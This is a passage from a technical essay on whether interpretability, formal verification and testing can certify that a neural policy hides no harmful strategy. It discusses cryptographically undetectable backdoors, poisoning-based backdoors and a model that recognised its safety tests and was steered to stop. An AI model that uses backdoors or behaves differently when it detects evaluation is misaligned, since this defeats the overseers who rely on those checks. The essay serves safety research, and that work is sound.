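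Neither Amodei nor Nanda claims that a scan could certify that no problems remain, though a scan that finds most of them would be very valuable. Amodei hopes to detect most problems with high probability, while Nanda doubts that the probability can be made high enough to rely on for the most advanced systems.

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for near-complete understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave that December, he described a case that had influenced him. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers measured how its activations differed between a prompt about a test and a prompt about a real user. When they subtracted that difference, the model seemed to stop recognising the tests, and the tests became useful again. The researchers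 had improved the evidence about the model's behaviour without explaining most of the network.

His team had also spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind. But he found them "pretty great" when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model and needed ideas, including unexpected ones. This is encouraging for the search for unknown strategies, because examiners need a reason to suspect something before they can test for it, though it doesn't help them show that they have found every strategy.

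ARC still had the more ambitious aim in 2026. Its plan depends on identifying the structure that training puts into a network, but ARC admitted in its June article that its researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The author wants good toy examples, which the very small networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection might provide, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Anthropic's target year, 2027, was less than three months away in October 2026.

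### Game-playing policies that researchers have taken apart

Policies for simple games are much smaller than language models, so they are a fairer test of whether anyone can explain a whole policy. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent trained on the video game CoinRun and found parts of its network that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles. When they edited the network to stop it responding to a particular hazard, the agent failed more often because of that hazard. This is good evidence that they had correctly identified what those parts detect.

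A list of detectors leaves open what the agent pursues, so knowing that the network detects coins doesn't show that the agent goes to the coin because it is looking for it. The agents that Langosco and colleagues later trained on this game generally ignored the coin once it had been moved. An agent can have a coin detector and still behave this way. The detector might help it recognise the end of a level, for instance, or have little influence on which way it runs. The two groups studied different agents, so the later result doesn't show how the earlier agent would have reacted to a moved coin. A list of detectors also gives no figure for the share of the agent's choices it explains.

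The research on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, goes further because it also explains how the network chooses between possible futures. Bush and colleagues looked for two specific concepts in the network, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. They avoided saliency maps, which can depend on subjective interpretation. Each concept has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. A simple formula applied to the 32 numbers that a layer of the network keeps for each square predicted these values much better than the same kind of formula applied to the visible board.

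They then changed those numbers to make the agent follow a different plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and marked squares on the short route as "never" in the network's activity. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Between 90% and 99% of interventions on the agent's own route succeeded, depending on the layer, as did between 56% and 81% of those on a box's route. Random changes of a similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time on average.

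These results don't measure how much of the network's behaviour its plans explain. A failed intervention might mean that the change was too weak, or that something outside the two concepts also influenced the choice. Bush and colleagues based their account of how the agent searches on examples of plans developing. They note that the plans they read from the network often had flaws, such as a missing arrow on a route the agent needed. Their method is a form of probing, so it could not have discovered a third concept.

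Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of a similar network instead of starting with chosen concepts. They tested their labels by changing channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in over 98% of cases for channels that represent the next action and 86% for those that represent box movements. It worked in only 53% for channels that represent the agent's own movements, which they attribute to the test including moments when the agent was pushing a box and those channels had no effect.

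Their understanding also let them improve the network. It had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares and failed on a larger zigzag level, apparently because long plans faded before they were complete. When they made the connections that extend plans 1.2 times as strong, the network solved that level, and at 1.4 times it solved one of 40 by 40 squares. They also found, unexpectedly, that the network's plans don't record how long a route is, although the reward penalises every step. The network tends to choose short routes because a short chain of planned moves connects a box to a target sooner. This difference from the reward is harmless, but an examiner would want to know about it.

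Even here, the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from 17 readable quantities, such as the positions of boxes and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66% for box-movement channels, which means the prediction explained roughly 44% of the variation. For the 21 unlabeled channels, the correlation was 40%, or roughly 16% of the variation. They regard these figures as lower limits because such a simple formula can't capture rejected plans or activity that builds up gradually.

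They also simplified their analysis by largely setting aside one of the network's two forms of memory, which most levels don't require. Replacing its contents with an average at the start of each step reduced the rate of solved levels by 21%, so the simplified account omits something that matters in about a fifth of the levels the network would otherwise solve.

Erasing the memory of the 37 channels that don't carry plans caused a 10.5% drop in the solve rate. This drop doesn't measure the importance of the unlabelled channels, because 16 of the 37 have labels and short-term calculations kept running in all 37. Even if the test had isolated the 21 unlabelled channels, a rule that made the agent trap a box in one rare arrangement would hardly affect the solve rate, which is an average over ordinary levels.

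Taufeeque and colleagues believe that theirs is the most detailed description of any network this complex, and they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. Their work makes many claims about the policy more credible, but it cannot support the claim that the policy contains nothing else.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

More work might close the gaps in the Sokoban explanation, but cryptography suggests that for some networks no feasible amount of inspection would be enough to show that nothing has been left out.

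A complete description of a policy is useful to examiners only if they can use it to find the behaviour they care about in a reasonable amount of time. ARC's June article points out that a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, would in principle completely describe AlphaZero, because anyone could run the program and obtain the same network. That description is faithful, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how AlphaZero plays.

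Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a neural network for approving loans. The network does well on the bank's tests, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results about whether the bank could discover the backdoor. In both, the bank may use any efficient method, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the network.

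The first result applies to every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A bank that can run the program but not look inside can't efficiently distinguish it from an honestly trained one. Even a bank that has the weights can't efficiently find a single application that the two programs would treat differently. But it might notice that the program contains something extra, because the added mechanism isn't hidden in the weights.

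In the second result, no efficient method can distinguish the tampered network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and the training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two types of network, each with a single hidden layer whose features come from random numbers. For one type, they assume that certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions are hard, which designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also assume. For the other, they assume that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

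The second result limits any program that inspects finished networks and certifies those in which it finds no backdoor. If the program is efficient and certifies 90% of the honest networks of one of these types, it must also certify about 90% of the tampered ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. It can avoid certifying tampered networks only by refusing nearly all the honest ones too. Better explanations wouldn't help, because the result covers every efficient method, including any not yet invented.

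These theorems are about classifiers, but a policy that picks one of several actions has the same form, and there is no obvious reason why the theorems wouldn't apply to policies. If their assumptions are true, they show that no efficient method of inspection can work on all networks, but they don't imply that every network is impossible to explain.

People can sometimes make a backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the network's answers, so that a very small change to the input can't change the result much. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and too much noise makes the answers worse. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change. The method would also do little about the cart's lamp, because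 turning on a lamp is not a small change to the input.

### Whether ordinary training produces such networks

One objection is that someone has to plant these backdoors on purpose. A company that trains its own policy has no reason to do so, and a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error probably contains no cryptography. The second result also depends on randomly drawn hidden-layer features, whereas most training repeatedly adjusts all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the first kind of backdoor can survive such adjustments, but they leave open whether the fully hidden kind can.

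Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of this reply. He considers attackers who can't choose the weights or the random numbers and can influence the network only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and trains the network to misbehave on the triggers. Kaneko points out that this training is itself a way of learning which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat it and then check whether the new network misbehaves on a given input. If the attacker's backdoor is wrong on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of normal inputs, the defender's reconstruction will be about as accurate.

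So a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to install in this way. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded. When recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

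This makes it less likely that a network would acquire a cryptographically protected strategy just by learning from examples. It is less helpful to examiners who don't know that a strategy exists. The defender in the proof already has a representative set of inputs with the triggers correctly marked, and Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide such a set. His result is about reconstructing a trigger, which he distinguishes from detecting that one exists. Someone with a list of lamp-on states marked "goes left" could quickly learn the cart's rule, but they would already know about the lamp.

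A strategy can also stay hidden without cryptographic protection. The 21 unlabelled Sokoban channels can probably be understood in principle, but researchers who looked carefully couldn't label them. For ordinary networks, the practical limits on explanation are likely to matter long before the theoretical ones.

### Watching the network learn

The other reply is that examiners can study the network while it is being trained. According to ARC's June article, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that the formal guarantee of this kind of scrambling isn't strong enough by itself to produce their fully hidden backdoors. But if someone did scramble a network's weights that well, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to monitor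 training and record each new structure as it forms, before later changes can obscure it.

This is a sensible response, because a certificate can then use evidence that the finished weights don't contain. Someone who watched every step of an honest training run would know that nobody had replaced the weights at the end. But checking that each step followed the rules isn't enough, because in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result, the firm can run the agreed training method correctly on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself, obtain a proof that the firm had drawn them properly, or have several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Proving that training was done correctly also takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

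Besides an honest record, ARC's plan requires someone to recognise a structure when it appears and work out what it does. The June article says ARC has no complete catalogue of the types of structure a network can contain, no good way to encode them, and no complete understanding of what to do after finding one.

Some behaviour may also never appear as a change during training. Suppose the cart's network receives the lamp as a number, 0 for off and 1 for on. While the lamp is off, the weights that connect this input to the rest of the network are multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the action and the standard learning algorithm doesn't adjust them. They keep their random starting values, which may send the cart left when the lamp comes on. A monitor that recorded only what training changed would miss these weights, so the record has to include the starting weights.

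## Formal verification of neural policies and its limits

Even if the cart's network has kept random starting weights on its lamp input, anyone can set that input to 1 and use the final weights to calculate which way the cart will go. A formal verifier does this kind of calculation for a range of inputs at once. It treats the weights as numbers in a formula, so it can prove a property without anyone knowing what the neurons represent, but someone must first specify that property.

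Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks on a single decision from checks on the loop between policy and environment. They also review methods that list every input on which a policy fails. Checks on a single decision are the most mature, and most of the other methods build on them.

### Checking a single decision

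A single-step check needs a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. The region contains every sensor reading within a certain error of the true one, and an output is unsafe if "forward" gets the highest score. The property holds if no input in the region produces an unsafe output.

A verifier can try to prove that no input in a given region leads to an unsafe output by calculating bounds that contain every output the network could produce for that region. If the bounds don't overlap the set of unsafe outputs, the property is proved. If they lie entirely inside that set, every input in the region violates the property. If they overlap it only partly, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be loose enough to include outputs that never occur.

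Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Many networks use a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in every neuron to replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose x is a vehicle's signed distance from the middle of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and y is how hard the policy brakes, calculated by adding the outputs of two neurons. Braking of 1.5 or more is unsafe. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2. That range includes unsafe values, so the calculation can't show that the policy is safe. In fact y never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never positive together, but interval arithmetic handles each neuron separately and loses that information.

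One remedy is to split the region. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1, with the neurons' roles reversed. Neither half can produce an output in the unsafe set, which proves the property for the whole region. Verifiers repeat this splitting wherever the bounds are too loose, but each further round can double the number of pieces.

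Another remedy is to track how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these linear bounds, x cancels out, which proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting. The program α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues used for their circuits, combines such bounds with splitting.

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) divides the inputs into flat-sided regions in which no neuron switches, then checks each region by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of zero and positive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most patterns match no input, but far too many may remain to check.

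Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of this work. They illustrate it with the two-neuron network above. (They say that its output always equals its input, but their equations give the absolute value of x, so this is true only when x isn't negative.) Suppose the question is whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1:

1. Set every value to 0, then raise y to 0.5 to meet the requirement.
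2. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, raise h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ no longer matches its input, so raise x to 0.5.
4. The second neuron now receives −0.5, so h₂ is correctly 0, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

The program considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only after it has had to correct that neuron several times. Katz and colleagues often found that after the program had split about 10% of the neurons in this way, it did not need to split the rest.

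A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, as the braking example shows. The Reluplex method is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Its developers had modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. The table takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks as surrogates for the table. Together the networks need only about 3 megabytes, but nobody can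 read them.

Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. Each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine ranges of time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height has its own network.

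Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks. These are six of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
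| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

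The second property turned out to be a poor specification. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The examiners learned this from the counterexamples and later judged it acceptable. The last counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

Verification time depends heavily on the size of the input region. For one situation, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that changing each input by up to 0.01, on the network's internal scale, would not alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

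Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and one of the ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per pair. Each program proved the property for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47.

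These results concern one piece of advice at a time. A proof that the aircraft will turn when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't show that the turn is early enough, or that the next piece of advice won't reverse it.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Proving that two aircraft never collide requires a model of how they move. One approach starts with the set of possible initial states, calculates every state reachable one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the system is safe over the time steps calculated. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses such reachable sets to prove safety for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS.

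Working backwards can be more efficient because there are often fewer bad states than starting states. A cart in cell 0 must have come from cell 1 with the lamp on, and before that from cell 2 and then cell 3, also with the lamp on. If the lamp can be on at the start, the search has found a run that fails.

Bak and Tran (2022) applied this idea to the full set of ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. This works for a network of any size or design with few input variables. They then divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and traced each one back second by second, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the instruction needed to reach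 the later state.

The search assumed conditions that favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every instruction immediately. The search still usually found a failure within a minute, and the same starting positions also led to collisions under the original, unrounded networks.

In one case, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the other aircraft was already moving out of its path. The networks then output a turn that brought the aircraft back into the path and caused a collision. The search found this harmful strategy using only a definition of "collision". In another case, the instruction changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but a network receives them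 as very different numbers.

Random testing would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated flights. When the aircraft began at different heights, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound, the rounded system never causes a collision under the stated assumptions. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original system could again cause a collision. They also proved the rounded system safe when both aircraft fly at fixed low speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft using the networks and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply only to a system that rounds its inputs before using them, so neither covers the original networks. Engineers could install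 such a system, but its decisions would be slightly coarser.

### Barrier functions, temporal logic and shields

To prove that a system stays safe for an unlimited time, engineers often use a barrier function, which assigns a number B to each state. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every bad state, and no step may take it from zero or more to below zero. The states where B isn't negative then form an invariant, so the system never reaches a bad state. For the cart with the lamp off, the cell number minus 3 is a barrier function. It is 0 at the start, rises with every move and is −3 in cell 0.

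For complicated systems, a second neural network can learn the barrier function, but someone must then prove that it meets these conditions. One way is to combine the policy, the rules of movement and the barrier network into one network. A single-step verifier can then check that no step crosses the barrier, which proves safety for runs of any length. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

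Another set of problems concerned the stability of a small drone moving in two dimensions. Two programs settled all 80, while PyRAT, which finished third in the competition overall, proved none. These problems model the drone with a neural network trained to imitate its movements, so a proof may not hold for the drone itself if the imitation is inaccurate.

Some requirements depend on what has already happened. Examiners can write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An example is "once the cart has been in cell 6, it never enters cell 5". To check this, a verifier has to track whether the cart has been in cell 6, which doubles the number of states from 20 to 40. Ten unrelated requirements like this could multiply the number of states by 1,024. Marzari and colleagues say that this growth makes formal verification infeasible for policies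 with many inputs or long runs.

A shield, which blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold, avoids having to prove anything about the policy. Rieder and colleagues calculate the risk that action a in state s leads to a violation within h steps as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′,

where P is the probability of reaching s′, and the risk from s′ assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from there. If the threshold allows some risk, the agent may end up in a state where every action exceeds it. The shield then needs a fallback, such as permitting only the least risky action.

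A shield with a limited horizon can also intervene too late. If a vehicle needs three steps to stop and the shield checks only two steps ahead, it won't detect an obstacle in time. A longer horizon solves this, but the calculation still needs a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have mainly demonstrated shields of this kind on small problems with discrete states.

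### Listing every unsafe input

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample doesn't show how common failures are or what they share. Enumeration methods try to describe every input that leads to an unsafe output.

This could help examiners discover an unknown strategy, because they can ask about an unusual action without knowing whether it does harm. If they asked for every state in which the cart goes left, they would get the ten lamp-on states and see that the lamp mattered. This would work only if the lamp were on the list of inputs.

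Exact enumeration is expensive. Marzari and colleagues give figures for VCAS, a network for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, on which an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Three approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. The same three methods did less well on other tasks:

| Task | Share of the unsafe region found | Time |
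|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.5–90.8% | 0.3–13 s |
| CartPole | 75.5–76.8% | 2–32 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1–76.5% | 12–85 s |
| Dubins rejoin (an aircraft joins a formation) | 78.7–90.1% | 66–656 s |

These approximations are useful for finding and repairing faults, but the missing 10% to 25% consists of unsafe inputs, and a whole strategy could lie there. To certify safety, an approximation must be guaranteed to contain every unsafe input. Everything outside it is then safe, even if it also includes many harmless inputs. Exact descriptions can be hard to use because they often break the unsafe region into so many small pieces that they exhaust the computer's memory and people can't make sense of them.

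### The scale reached by 2026

The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled all 18 problems on VGG16. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to a particular image could alter its classification, with changes allowed in anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The same program settled 38 of 60 problems on other image classifiers, where most of the problems had been chosen to be difficult.

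A large parameter count therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from being verified. But each of these proofs covers only one decision in a small neighbourhood of a chosen image, whereas a certificate for a policy has to cover all the inputs the policy may receive.

Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for policies in closed loop, so no comparable ranking of them exists. Bak and Tran analyzed 45 networks with 13,500 hidden neurons in total, which is large compared with the control tasks in the competition. However, their proofs cover only the rounded system, and only at certain speeds.

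Policies that use camera images are especially difficult to verify. One set of problems in a verification competition concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates the controller's camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier has to consider only these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine verifiers settled all 60 problems. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If it never produces an image with a vehicle on the taxiway, the proofs don't show what the controller would do when one is there.

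Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 programs for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. One early prototype had 955 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second and had no penalties, is by its own description "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI system. The organisers hope eventually to require every program to supply a proof that others can check, so who or what wrote the program would matter less.

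### Worst-case cost

Faster verifiers can't remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has a list of n clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for conditions that hold and 0 for those that don't, two simple layers can calculate

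c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise, then adds up the results. Its output can reach n, the number of clauses, only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

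This applies to the worst case, and many individual cases are easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables, and four programs settled them all.

The result also affects how short a safety certificate can be. A counterexample is a single input, and anyone can check it by running the network. Computer scientists generally believe that the absence of a counterexample doesn't always have an equally short proof. If they are right, some safe networks have no proof of safety short enough to check. Explanations face the same limit, because a short explanation would itself be such a proof if people could quickly check that it matched the network and implied safety. Such explanations may exist for many useful networks, but under the same assumption they can't exist for all safe ones.

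Measuring the unsafe region exactly is harder still. Marzari and colleagues describe it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3-SAT. Counting can be difficult even when finding one solution is easy. Some methods therefore bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region instead.

### Undecidability

A more fundamental objection is that no program can answer such questions at all. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

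The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, so it doesn't settle the matter for a fixed, finite network, which always finishes after the same number of steps. An ACAS Xu network that receives five 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. Checking them all would eventually give the right answer but is infeasible in practice. Complete verifiers reach the same answer much sooner.

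The problem returns when the policy can interact with its surroundings without limit. Suppose an agent can write in an endless notebook and reread its notes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a fixed, finite table of rules can carry out any computation with such a memory, and a small network can store that table. The agent could be built to press a button only when its computation finishes. Turing also proved that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether a computation will finish, so no verifier can always tell whether the agent will press the button.

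Real notebooks and computers are finite, so the question is again decidable in principle. This doesn't help much in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Limiting the number of steps also makes the question decidable, but the proof then covers only that many steps.

Undecidability still allows proofs about particular systems. If the button isn't connected to anything, pressing it does no harm, whatever the agent computes. Engineers can choose designs with a simple invariant, but they can't expect every policy they are given to have one.

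### Long runs, memory and several agents

Over a long run, loose bounds can become useless well before undecidability matters. Suppose a policy halves a vehicle's distance from the middle of the lane at every step. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the middle is within about a millimetre after ten steps. But a verifier that bounds the position and the correction separately ignores that the correction depends on the position. It allows for a vehicle at 1 metre being steered half a metre further away, so its bound grows to 1.5 metres after one step and about 58 metres after ten.

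Better methods keep the connection in this simple case, but curved movements and interacting neurons cause similar losses. Marzari and colleagues report that reachable sets become more conservative as the horizon grows. A verifier can compensate by splitting the starting region, but this takes more computation. Rare events make this worse, because worst-case methods may greatly exaggerate the danger over a long run, while probabilistic methods must capture events that hardly ever happen.

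To verify a policy with memory, a verifier has to account for which memories are possible. Recurrent networks, such as the Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, carry internal numbers from one step to the next. Suppose the cart's network stores the number of steps so far and the number of steps with the lamp on. The second number can't exceed the first, but if each is bounded separately, the bounds could allow five lamp-on steps in a run of two steps. A verifier might then report a failure that no real history can produce. Marzari and colleagues say that existing methods have no general way to tell possible memories from impossible ones. Some methods instead check the network over a fixed number of steps, but this doesn't cover strategies that depend on something earlier than those steps.

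Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a history of varying length with a mechanism called attention, which, unlike a ReLU network, isn't made of linear pieces. The competition included two tiny transformers for images, with two or three layers each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, while another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. ACT may have been better at this task, but a false proof would have been hard to detect, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed these problems, had removed any with easily found counterexamples. ACT was penalised for ten answers on other problems.

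With several agents, the numbers of states multiply, so ten carts with 20 states each have about 10 trillion combinations. Marzari and colleagues therefore consider checking each member of a team separately and counting the team as unsafe if any member can violate the property. They leave open when this is enough. It isn't enough for two carts approaching a crossing, each with the rule "enter only if the crossing is empty". Both may look at the same moment, see an empty crossing and collide inside it, although neither broke its rule. Separate checks would also have missed the cooperation between OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

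### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Verification methods usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every calculation. A common 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits. In that format, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100 million. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

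A network could be built to exploit rounding errors. Suppose one neuron calculates max(0, 1 − s), where s is 100 million plus 1 minus 100 million. In exact arithmetic, s is always 1, so the neuron is always 0, and a verifier could correctly prove that nothing connected to it ever affects the output. On a machine that rounds and adds in the order given, s is 0, so the neuron switches on and activates any strategy that depends on it. The same network might pass every test on a machine that adds the numbers in a different order. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a clear example, but smaller rounding errors can still change a decision when two actions have almost equal scores.

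The verifier's own calculations can go wrong in the same way. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 main calculation steps and corrected it if it grew too large. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples. A counterexample now fully counts only if it violates the exact property when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it still earns its points, but the organisers don't use it to declare another program's proof wrong. They acknowledge that the result in a borderline case may change when a computer runs the network differently.

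Bak and Tran's method, which rounds the inputs, avoids much of this difficulty because it runs the network itself rather than reasoning about an idealised version. The result still applies to the aircraft only if its computer gives the same answers as the computer that did the checking. Because the list of inputs is finite, engineers could test this by running the whole list on the aircraft's hardware.

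## What testing can and cannot rule out

Engineers can test a policy on every possible input only if there are fairly few. Otherwise they have to test a sample and infer how the policy will behave on the others. Tests run the actual policy on its real hardware, so they include the effects of rounding errors, and nobody needs to understand the weights. Testers have to recognise a failure when it happens, but they don't have to know in advance which strategy will cause it.

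### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, and testers watch N independent runs. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, they look for the value at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

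p ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is therefore 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. To lower the bound to one in a billion, testers need three billion clean runs. If the cart takes six seconds to reach its goal, that is about 570 years of testing, or seven months with a thousand carts running at once.

The 95% means that a policy that fails more often than the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular policy fails less often than the bound, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

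A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N. If the developers retrain the policy to fix the fault, they have a new policy, and the count of clean runs restarts from zero.

The bound assumes the runs are independent. Suppose testers run the cart 1,000 times in each of ten buildings, and each building's lamp stays on or off all day. They have 10,000 runs but only ten independent observations of the lamp, so for failures that depend on the lamp, the bound is about 26%.

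The bound also assumes that the test runs come from the same conditions as deployment. If the lamp is off in all 10,000 tests but on throughout 2% of real runs, the cart will fail in 2% of real runs, about 67 times the bound. More tests with the lamp off would lower the bound without making it any more relevant to deployment. A random sample of 300 real runs would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one with the lamp on.

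### Very high reliability

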